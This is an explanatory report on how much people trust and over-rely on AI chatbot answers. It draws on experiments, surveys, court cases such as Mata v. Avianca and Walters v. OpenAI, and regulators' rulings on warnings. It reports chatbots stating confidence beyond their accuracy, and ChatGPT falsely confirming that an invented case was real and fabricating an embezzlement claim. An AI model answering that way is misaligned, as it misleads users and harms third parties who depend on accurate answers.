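Shaw told Wharton Executive Education (2026) that AI "speaks with confidence, carries few markers of doubt". Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested commercially available models and found that their confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. The models were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. Users who rely on a model's certainty will therefore be misled most on hard questions, where they are also least able to spot errors.

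A friendly tone may also lead people to accept errors, although the evidence is weaker. In the study by Yazan and colleagues, half the participants got a warm chatbot that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis, while the other half got the same information in a neutral tone. The warm tone roughly doubled the odds that a person agreed with a wrong answer, but the plausible range ran from almost no increase to a nearly fourfold increase.

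Warmth did not clearly reduce the number of questions people got right. Each question had three wrong options, so the warm chatbot may mostly have persuaded people who would otherwise have picked another wrong option. Warmth also had no clear effect on whether people checked the answers. Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's tone when they explained their decisions, and four of those disliked it. Warmth here differs from sycophancy because the chatbot did not adjust its answers to suit the user.

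Links increase trust in AI search answers even when the links are broken or invented. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 US adults text from Google's AI Overviews on nine subjects, including gun control, vaccines and inflation. They added reference links for some participants and randomly made some of those links broken or invented. Links increased both trust in the text and willingness to share it, and invalid links did so as much as valid ones.

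The links had a clear effect on only three of the nine subjects. The study also measured stated trust on a scale, not whether people believed a false claim or acted on it. Still, it suggests that many readers treat a link as a sign of quality without opening it. Audits suggest that this trust is often misplaced. Oumi, for example, found that more than half of Google's correct answers were not fully supported by their links.

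Other people's opinions had a similar effect. Li and Aral picked a percentage at random and told some participants that this share of users had found an answer helpful. People trusted the answer less when the percentage was low than when it was high.

Surprisingly, time pressure did not make people noticeably more willing to accept a chatbot's errors in Shaw and Nave's second experiment, which had 485 participants. Those given only 30 seconds per puzzle consulted the chatbot slightly less often than those without this limit (on 50% of puzzles, compared with 54%) and followed its wrong answers about as often (72% of the time, compared with 75%). They solved fewer puzzles, but so did hurried people working without the chatbot. Thirty seconds may have been too short for some people to type a question and read the reply.

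Past good experience probably builds trust, but these studies don't prove it. Yazan and colleagues found that frequent users trusted chatbots more, as did Li and Aral. One participant told Yazan and colleagues, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it". But people who already trust chatbots will also use them more. Yazan and colleagues found no clear effect from whether the chatbot's first answer was right, though one answer is very different from months of use. Researchers could learn more by giving one group of new users a more accurate chatbot than another group for several weeks, then testing both groups on the same errors.

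### People who say they distrust AI

Surveys seem to show the opposite of over-trust. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, about half of the Americans who had seen AI summaries in search results said they trusted them at least somewhat, and only 6% trusted them a lot. A 2024 poll by KFF, an American health policy organisation, found that about one in six adults used chatbots for health information at least once a month, but that most adults, including most AI users, were not confident that the information was accurate.

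People also trusted text less, on average, and were less willing to share it when they thought an AI had written it. Li and Aral tested this by showing the same text to some participants as an ordinary search result and to others as an AI answer. The drop in willingness to share held up in every check, but the drop in trust was less certain because its statistical significance changed in one of them.

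Shekar and colleagues found a similar preference for human sources. Members of the public trusted accurate AI answers more when told they came from a doctor, and experts rated AI answers more highly when they didn't know the source.

This evidence counts against the idea that people believe anything a chatbot tells them. But it compares trust in AI with trust in something else, while over-trust means believing AI is right more often than it is. Someone who thinks search results are right 95% of the time and AI answers 90% of the time trusts AI less than search. If the AI answers are right only 80% of the time, that person still over-trusts them by ten percentage points.

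Trust can also depend on how risky the question is. *Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test* (2023), an early study, found that the public trusted chatbots to answer lower-risk health questions. Someone who tells a pollster that she distrusts AI on health may be thinking of cancer, and may still ask a chatbot about a cough that turns out to be serious.

Users can also trust chatbots too little. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) points out that people who avoid a model's advice can miss out on improvements in performance. In the study by Yazan and colleagues, people often rejected the chatbot's answer when they thought the question was too hard for it. This helped them avoid its errors, but they rejected more right answers than wrong ones, so they did slightly worse overall. Some participants looked up every answer on the web and said they preferred what they found there, even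 though ordinary web pages did not make them more accurate.

### Correct medical answers that users did not use

The largest recent experiment on medical advice shows how easily researchers could mistake another problem for over-trust. Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 UK adults for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026). Each read one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a young man with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered.

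Some participants had to consult one of three chatbots, which ran on GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and most searched the web or relied on their own knowledge.

The models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the scenarios directly. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as those of chatbot users. People with and without chatbots chose the right next step about equally often, in roughly 43% of cases.

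GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when it was given the whole scenario, but in only 65.7% of its conversations with users. The two other models showed similar drops. In 30 conversations examined closely, 16 users left important information out of their first message, and only seven of them added more symptoms later.

People also lost information after the chatbot replied. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations or more, but people included one in their final answers about half as often. They would have scored much better if they had copied everything the chatbot suggested, so over-trust cannot be the main explanation for their poor results.

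On average, the chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of those were relevant. Users named 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they were hardly better than the chatbots at picking out the right ones. Some users may have disbelieved a correct suggestion, which would be under-reliance. Others may have overlooked it, forgotten it or not understood that it mattered.

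The replies were also sometimes inconsistent. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Some users may well have trusted bad advice like this. Two participants seemed to judge the chatbot as they would a person, and one of them said "the AI seemed pretty confident". But most of the gap between the models and their users seems to come from poor communication.

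That distinction affects the remedy, because a warning to trust the chatbot less would not help a patient who forgot to mention a stiff neck, and it might lead another patient to ignore a correct suggestion. A chatbot could instead ask about the neck, as a doctor would, and then state plainly which possibility was most urgent.

### Court filings and chat records

Outside the laboratory, the clearest examples of over-reliance come from court filings that cite nonexistent cases. In Mata v. Avianca (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief citing fake decisions generated by ChatGPT. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and the chatbot replied that it was. He told the judge he had not realised the program could generate fake cases. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

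Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, maintains a public database of court decisions about such filings. It had passed 500 cases by November 2025 and has kept growing. Many cases involve people representing themselves, but many also involve lawyers, even though lawyers have professional duties and can check easily using legal databases.

The count shows that over-reliance is common enough to trouble courts in many countries, and that training and serious consequences do not always prevent it. Like other incident counts, it cannot give a rate, because nobody knows how many filings people have written with AI or how many invented cases went unnoticed.

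A false citation does not prove over-trust either, since the lawyer may have suspected a problem and filed anyway to meet a deadline.

*Who's in Charge?*, a January 2026 study from Anthropic, used software to classify about 1.5 million real conversations with Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand showed a severe risk that the chatbot would distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. Because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, even that low rate would involve many conversations.

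But this is not a rate of over-reliance, which would require knowing which answers were wrong and what users did next. The conversation usually ends before that. Someone who says "thanks" and leaves may follow the answer, ignore it or ring a doctor.

Chat records can also make users look less careful than they are. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, almost 60% of people never sent the chatbot a message, but about 72% opened at least one other source. Someone reading only the chat record would have missed most of the checking.

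### Does the age of the model matter?

Newer models make fewer mistakes, so people have fewer wrong answers to accept. Yazan and colleagues had planned to use questions that chatbots had recently failed in their experiment, but current models could answer most of them, so the researchers had to write five of the six questions themselves.

Whether people accept the errors they see is a separate question. The table shows where the errors in each experiment came from, because their source largely determines how well the result applies to newer models.

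| Study | Model | Source of the errors | What a newer model would probably change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatharioti and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | A mistake the model tended to make about one car | A good deal, since current tools can look up the figure |
| Shekar and colleagues | An older language model | Answers that doctors rated less accurate | Fewer bad answers; readers might still not recognise them |
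| Steyvers and colleagues | GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a small GPT-4o | The models' own mistakes on selected questions | Perhaps little, since people were about equally poor at spotting errors from all three |
| Li and Aral | Google's AI Overviews | Links that the researchers had made invalid | Little, since every group saw the same text |
| Bean and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, in autumn 2024 | Missing information and the models' own mistakes | Possibly a lot, if newer models ask better questions |
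| Shaw and Nave | GPT-4o | Wrong answers that the researchers dictated | Little about how people respond to an error, but such errors would be rarer |
| Yazan and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Real wrong answers that the researchers selected | Little about how people respond, but again fewer errors |

Bean and colleagues' result most needs repeating. They warn that better scores on medical tests may not lead to better results with real users, and in their data the models' exam scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the same models. But a model that prompted patients for missing symptoms could fix much of the first loss they found, and only a new trial with real people would show whether current models do.

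The errors that remain in newer models' answers could also be harder to spot. Readers may miss a single wrong detail in an otherwise excellent answer because they have seen no obvious blunder to make them careful.

### Where over-reliance is greatest

Trust in AI is the most consistent predictor of accepting a chatbot's wrong answers. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, a person whose trust was one standard deviation above average (higher than about five people in six) had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer as someone with average trust. In the study by Yazan and colleagues, the same difference in trust roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer. Trusting people were also less likely to open other sources, but their trust helped them when the chatbot was right.

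Intelligence and education predict over-trust less reliably. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who scored higher on a short reasoning test were much less likely to follow wrong answers, but in the second, scores did not predict how often people followed the chatbot's advice. Li and Aral found that people with degrees trusted AI answers more than people without them, although links increased trust more among those without degrees. These findings do not show that over-trust is mainly a problem among less educated people.

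People who scored higher on a questionnaire about AI terms were better at finding the right answer when Yazan and colleagues' chatbot was wrong, although they did not check more often. But people who said they knew the topic were more likely to agree with the chatbot's errors, perhaps because the wrong answers were chosen to be plausible and sounded like something they had read before.

The highest measured rate, Shaw and Nave's 80%, came from puzzles whose wrong answers already appeal to most people. Ordinary questions can also have appealing wrong answers, as when a landlord asks whether he may refuse a tenant who pays with a voucher and hopes the answer is yes. Users are also likely to over-rely on a chatbot when they cannot judge its answer at all, as with the specialist exam questions that Steyvers and colleagues used, but then they may have no better option than to believe it or look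 elsewhere.

Rewards and feedback made the biggest difference. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, 450 people did similar puzzles online. Some earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% for people without rewards or feedback. They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92%, compared with 88%), so they were better at judging the chatbot, not just more suspicious of it. They still followed more than half of the wrong answers, and the experiment does not separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

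## Whether telling users to check is enough

Companies that run chatbots and AI search often answer complaints by pointing out that they told users to check the answers. OpenAI made this argument in Walters v. OpenAI, an American libel case about an accusation ChatGPT made up. It told the court there was "near universal consensus that responsible use of AI includes fact-checking", and that a line below ChatGPT's text box had warned of "inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

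Written out in steps, the defence is:

1. The provider tells users that answers may be wrong.
2. Users can check an answer before they act on it.
3. A reasonable person would check.
4. So a user who doesn't check should bear the loss.

Even if the first three statements are true, the fourth covers only the user's own loss. If a landlord turns away a tenant on a chatbot's advice, the tenant never saw the answer and so couldn't check it. If a search summary falsely calls a shop a scam, the owner can see that the summary is wrong, but the damage comes from customers who believe it. A provider answering these people has to argue that its warning stops readers from believing the false claim.

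The defence also works only if a single party can be at fault. Both may be careless, the user in not checking an answer and the provider in not testing it.

### What users are told

Warnings had largely disappeared from chatbots' medical answers by early 2025. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 common patient questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, three times each. The share of replies with a disclaimer that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice fell from 26.3% for the one 2022 model to 12.4% for 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 models and 0.97% for 2025 models.

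Part of that fall could reflect a change in which companies' models were counted. But OpenAI's models alone show the same decline, from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4 and none for GPT-4.5. Even the early models often left out warnings on dangerous subjects. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 81% of its replies about mental health but in only 0.3% of those about medicines and drug interactions.

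The researchers also tested medical images and reported that the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% to 1.05%. The second figure is hard to reconcile with their own results for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which added a disclaimer for 69% of chest X-rays and about 27% of mammograms. A simple average of their results for the four 2025 models is closer to 10%.

The count did not include advice to see a doctor, which is probably more useful to a patient than "I am an AI". Sharma and colleagues also accessed the models through developer APIs rather than chat websites, so they would have missed any fixed warning displayed under the chat box. The newest models in the count date from early 2025, so it cannot show what current chatbots do.

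Some providers now put the warning on the page, so it is always there. But the warning is the same for a football score and a drug dose, and the chatbot can contradict it, as New York's did.

### Italy's case against DeepSeek

In April 2025, the Italian Competition Authority (2025) opened a case against the Chinese developer DeepSeek for not telling users enough about hallucinations. DeepSeek's chat page carried the line "Generated by AI, for reference only", in English even when the user wrote in Italian. Answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine and law included a similar note. DeepSeek argued that these notices were sufficient and that no company had found a way to eliminate hallucinations.

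DeepSeek nevertheless offered to display a permanent line in Italian under the text box, telling users that answers may be inaccurate and should always be checked. The same message would appear on the sign-up page, and a shorter one would appear inside answers on medical, legal and financial subjects. DeepSeek also offered to translate its terms of use and try to reduce hallucinations, for example by filtering poor material out of its training data.

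The authority judged the new line effective because it was in Italian, included the word "always", explicitly mentioned inaccuracies and stood out through its colour and type. These are sensible improvements, since "for reference only" is vague. But the authority assessed the line's wording and appearance and did not test whether people who see it check more often.

Because its objection was about information, the authority considered the notices enough to meet it and treated the promise to reduce hallucinations as a welcome extra. In April the Italian Competition Authority (2026) announced that it had closed this case and two others, against the French developer Mistral and the chatbot service NOVA AI, without finding that any of the companies had broken the law. The cases therefore do not establish that the old notices were illegal, or that the new ones would protect a company from a claim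 by someone its chatbot had injured.

### What a check can find

Users can easily check an answer that summarises a page and links to it, but a claim the model has invented is much harder to check because no page contains it and few contradict it. If a model invents a criminal record for a musician, a user who searches for the record and finds nothing may conclude either that he has none or that the search missed it.

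Even a careful reader might have struggled to spot the mistake in the summary about the Munich publishers. The summary linked to a law firm's warning about a different company, which could have revealed the error. But one of the summary's accusations was that the shop had changed its name, so a reader could have taken the other company's name as confirmation.

People can also open a good source and still get the answer wrong. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 Americans hard factual questions with answers from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Some answers came with three real and mostly accurate links. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened at least one link got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who opened none. Opening a source probably helped, but participants chose for themselves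 whether to click. The researchers had also picked questions that most people got wrong in a trial run, so the figures may not apply to easy questions.

Some users check with the chatbot itself, as one of the lawyers in Mata v. Avianca did, and as Bowen Wan did when she worried about reducing her seizure drug. A person in a crisis may have nobody else they are willing to ask. If they feel hopeless and aren't looking for facts, the advice to "check important information" gives them nothing to look up.

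### How often people check

In everyday browsing, people seldom open the links in AI summaries. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025, including 68,879 different Google searches, of which 18% produced a summary. People clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits to pages with one. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They ended their browsing session after 26% of the pages with a summary and 16% of the others.

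The gap between 8% and 15% doesn't prove that summaries stop people from clicking. Longer searches and questions produce summaries more often, and some of those questions need only a short answer. Pew Research Center reran the searches in April to see which ones produced a summary, so it may have put some visits in the wrong group. People who ran a second search may have been checking the first answer. Google has changed the model behind its summaries since then, and users' habits may have changed too.

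The 1% figure still counts against a defence that depends on users opening links. Even in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, where the only task was to find the right answer, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link and only 45 opened one every time they could.

Not checking is also often reasonable when little is at stake, so the third step of the defence is false for much of what people ask. That step is most convincing when the stakes are obvious, the user is competent and a reliable source is easy to reach. All three conditions held for the lawyers who filed invented cases. Jake Moffatt also had the correct fare policy one click away, but the tribunal did not expect him to check it.

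### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of the website AmmoLand.com, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, had brought against Washington State's attorney general. ChatGPT accurately summarised passages of the complaint that he pasted in, but when he gave it a link, it replied that it could not open web pages. He tried the link twice more, and ChatGPT then produced a summary containing an invented accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled the foundation's money.

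Walters sued OpenAI for libel in Georgia and lost in May 2025 without a trial. *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), a commentary from the American think tank AEI, quotes Judge Tracie Cason's finding that a "reasonable reader" in Riehl's position would not have thought ChatGPT was stating "actual facts".

Riehl had unusually good reasons to doubt ChatGPT's answers. Goldman notes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that Riehl sat on the foundation's board, had seen OpenAI's disclaimers and knew from experience that ChatGPT could invent things. ChatGPT had also replied that it could not read the document and that its knowledge ended in September 2021, before the lawsuit began. According to the ABA Journal, Riehl found within about an hour and a half that the claims were untrue, and he never published them.

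The ruling is therefore weak evidence that a general warning is enough. The general warning told Riehl that ChatGPT sometimes makes mistakes. The message about the link was much more useful because it told him that this summary could not have come from the document. It would have been better still if ChatGPT had then declined to write the summary.

The warnings were also only one of three independent reasons the court gave for rejecting the claim, according to *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026). The court also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and that he could not recover damages. He had admitted that he suffered no actual loss. Goldman thinks the case was too weak to teach much, but points out that if disclaimers are enough to defeat a libel claim, lawsuits of this kind have no future.

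AEI welcomes the ruling because it encourages AI companies to warn users and reduce errors, and journalists to verify what they publish. The point about journalists is fair, but a warning costs almost nothing, so companies would have less reason to spend money on accuracy if it were a complete defence. Cason did not treat it as one, since she separately considered what OpenAI had done to reduce hallucinations.

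Her reasoning about warnings applies only if the reader doubted the claim. If Wolf River Electric is right that customers cancelled contracts because of a false AI Overview, those customers believed it, and a warning that didn't make them doubt it did not protect the company.

### Paragraph 43 of the Munich judgment

Google used the same defence against the Munich publishers, arguing that users could compare a summary with the linked pages and knew not to trust AI blindly. In paragraph 43 of its judgment, LG München I accepted that both points might be true but still rejected the defence. Whoever makes a statement is normally responsible for it, even if further research can disprove it.

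The judges relied on older cases about people who read only the front page of a magazine. German courts can hold a publisher responsible for a headline that makes a complete claim by itself, even if the article inside gives the full story. The same rule applies to short previews on websites and in apps. The judges considered an AI summary similar because readers can understand it without opening anything else.

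They added that a summary would be much less useful if everyone thought it unreliable and had to check every link. This is a good reply to a company that offers summaries to save people time. Google could answer that users need to check only the important claims and would still save time on the rest. But an accusation of fraud is an important claim, and most people deciding whether to buy a magazine will go to another shop rather than check it.

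Google's public statements also gave users a reason not to check its answers. After the ruling, a spokesperson quoted by Connor said the company invests heavily to ensure that "the vast majority of answers provide accurate information". That may well be right, but users who believe it will see little need to open the links.

The court's finding that the summary gave no sign of being unreliable is the easiest to dispute, but it seems fair on the facts in the judgment. The judgment describes a label, "Übersicht mit KI" (AI overview), and three dots that opened a box headed "Informationen zur Quelle" (information about the source), but quotes no warning about errors. The label warns only readers who already know that AI makes mistakes, and a reader has to suspect a problem before opening a menu about sources. The finding is harder to square with the court's concession that users may know they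 need to check. Perhaps the judges meant that people can know AI makes mistakes and still have no reason to doubt the answer in front of them.

A visible warning such as "AI can make mistakes" would have weakened this finding but probably would not have changed the result. The judges' main point was that the provider remains responsible for a statement even when readers can disprove it, and readers cannot tell from a general warning which statement is false.

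The two courts considered different readers. Cason asked what one well-informed man understood, and the evidence showed that he had doubted the answer and disproved it. The Munich judges had to consider anyone who might search for the shop, including hurried people who had never heard of hallucinations. Walters also wanted damages, while the publishers wanted Google to stop. A court can consistently refuse damages to someone who lost nothing and order a company to stop repeating a falsehood that other people may believe.

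### What reduces over-reliance in experiments

Links helped participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment, although most never opened them. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

| What came with the answer | Agreed with wrong answers | Agreed with right answers | Average time when the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% | 67.2% | 53 seconds |
| Links | 68.2% | 73.4% | 83 seconds |
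| An explanation | 82.8% | 78.2% | 63 seconds |
| An explanation and links | 76.9% | 79.9% | 86 seconds |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Links made them agree less with wrong answers and slightly more with right ones. But most chatbots explain their answers, and with an explanation present, links reduced agreement with wrong answers by only about six percentage points and took people an extra 23 seconds. These links led to relevant pages, but Li and Aral found that broken or invented links increase trust as much as real ones do, so a provider that adds links without checking them may make over-trust worse.

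Visible contradictions had a larger effect. One of Theta's answers stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is just under half. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained contradictions, and the researchers had not planted them, so those three questions may have differed in other ways. Software could look for contradictions and point them out.

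*To Rely or Not to Rely?* reports another experiment, which tested a warning directly. In it, 400 people answered two difficult logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered first on their own, then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answer. Half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong. One group saw ordinary advice, a second saw the same advice followed by a reminder to verify it, and a third saw coloured highlighting on words the model had generated with low confidence. The fourth group saw the reasoning without the final answer and had to work out the answer themselves.

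On the logic questions, all three changes helped people resist wrong advice. Highlighting and withholding the answer also tended to make them use right advice less, though that drop could have been chance. Only the reminder clearly improved the balance between following right and wrong advice. On the bean jars, none of the three clearly improved that balance. By one measure, withholding the answer made people ignore more good advice. They also took significantly longer. Highlighting had the least effect, and people liked it less.

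None of the changes clearly raised the number of logic questions people got right in the end. Across all groups, accuracy rose from 36.0% before the chatbot's advice to 46.1% after it. It would have reached 62.1% if everyone had always known whether to trust themselves or the chatbot.

The good result for the reminder supports providers who rely on warnings, but it came from a session of about ten minutes in which people saw the reminder beside each of four answers. The researchers warn that people may learn to ignore a message that never changes, so the reminder could have much less effect on someone who has seen it under a thousand good answers.

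Two other remedies, expressing uncertainty and forcing users to pause, have weaker support here. Steyvers and colleagues found that stated doubt lowers people's confidence in an answer, but Kim and colleagues note that only some ways of expressing uncertainty have helped people rely on models appropriately. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* cites earlier research in which delays and similar obstacles made people think harder about a computer's advice, but the closest it came to testing a forced pause was withholding the answer.

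Pausing for ten seconds before each of 100 answers also takes up about 17 minutes of the user's time. If the pauses stop the user from accepting one wrong answer, they are worthwhile only if that mistake would have done more harm than losing 17 minutes. This favours pauses before advice about drug doses or dismissing staff, but not before bus times.

### When a warning makes people reject right answers

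Whether a warning helps depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. Suppose, using invented figures, that a warning leads people to reject ten more of every 100 wrong answers and three more of every 100 right ones. Some of the changes above seemed to produce a similar pattern.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Mistakes prevented per 100 answers | Right answers rejected per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
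| 50%, as in the logic test | 5 | 1.5 |
| 9%, as Oumi measured for Google's summaries | 0.9 | 2.7 |

The same general warning can prevent about three mistakes for each right answer lost when a system is often wrong, but lose three right answers for each mistake prevented when the system is accurate. Experiments with many wrong answers will therefore overstate how useful general warnings are for accurate systems.

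When a warning makes users doubt a correct answer, the harm may be small if they look it up elsewhere. A patient who rings a pharmacist to confirm a dose loses five minutes, but one who doubts correct advice to call an ambulance may die. Providers should therefore be careful about attaching the same warning to every medical answer, especially in emergencies.

### Which duties a warning can meet

A warning can meet a duty to inform, which was the duty in the Italian cases. A clear sentence in the user's own language meets it better than "for reference only". A warning can also be a fair reason to reduce what a provider owes a user, such as a lawyer with access to a case database, who ignored an easy and obvious way to check.

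Telling users to check answers does little for people outside the conversation. The rejected tenant, the accused shop and a woman whose stalker uses a chatbot all depend on what someone else does with an answer. A provider can protect them only by preventing the answer, correcting it or acting on their complaints.

A general warning is also not enough when the provider already knows about a specific error. New York told users to double-check everything but did not tell them that the bot had been wrong about tips.

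The law also limits how far a warning protects a company. Many American courts will not let a company rely on a warning if the company could reasonably have made the product safer. Under the EU's new product liability rules, companies cannot use their terms to exclude liability for the injuries the rules cover. A company could still argue, sometimes correctly, that a good warning made its product less dangerous.

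The most useful warnings name the danger, so that users don't have to find it themselves. A customer who asks Fell Outdoor's bot about lighting a stove in a closed tent needs to be warned about the fumes, not just told to verify the answer.
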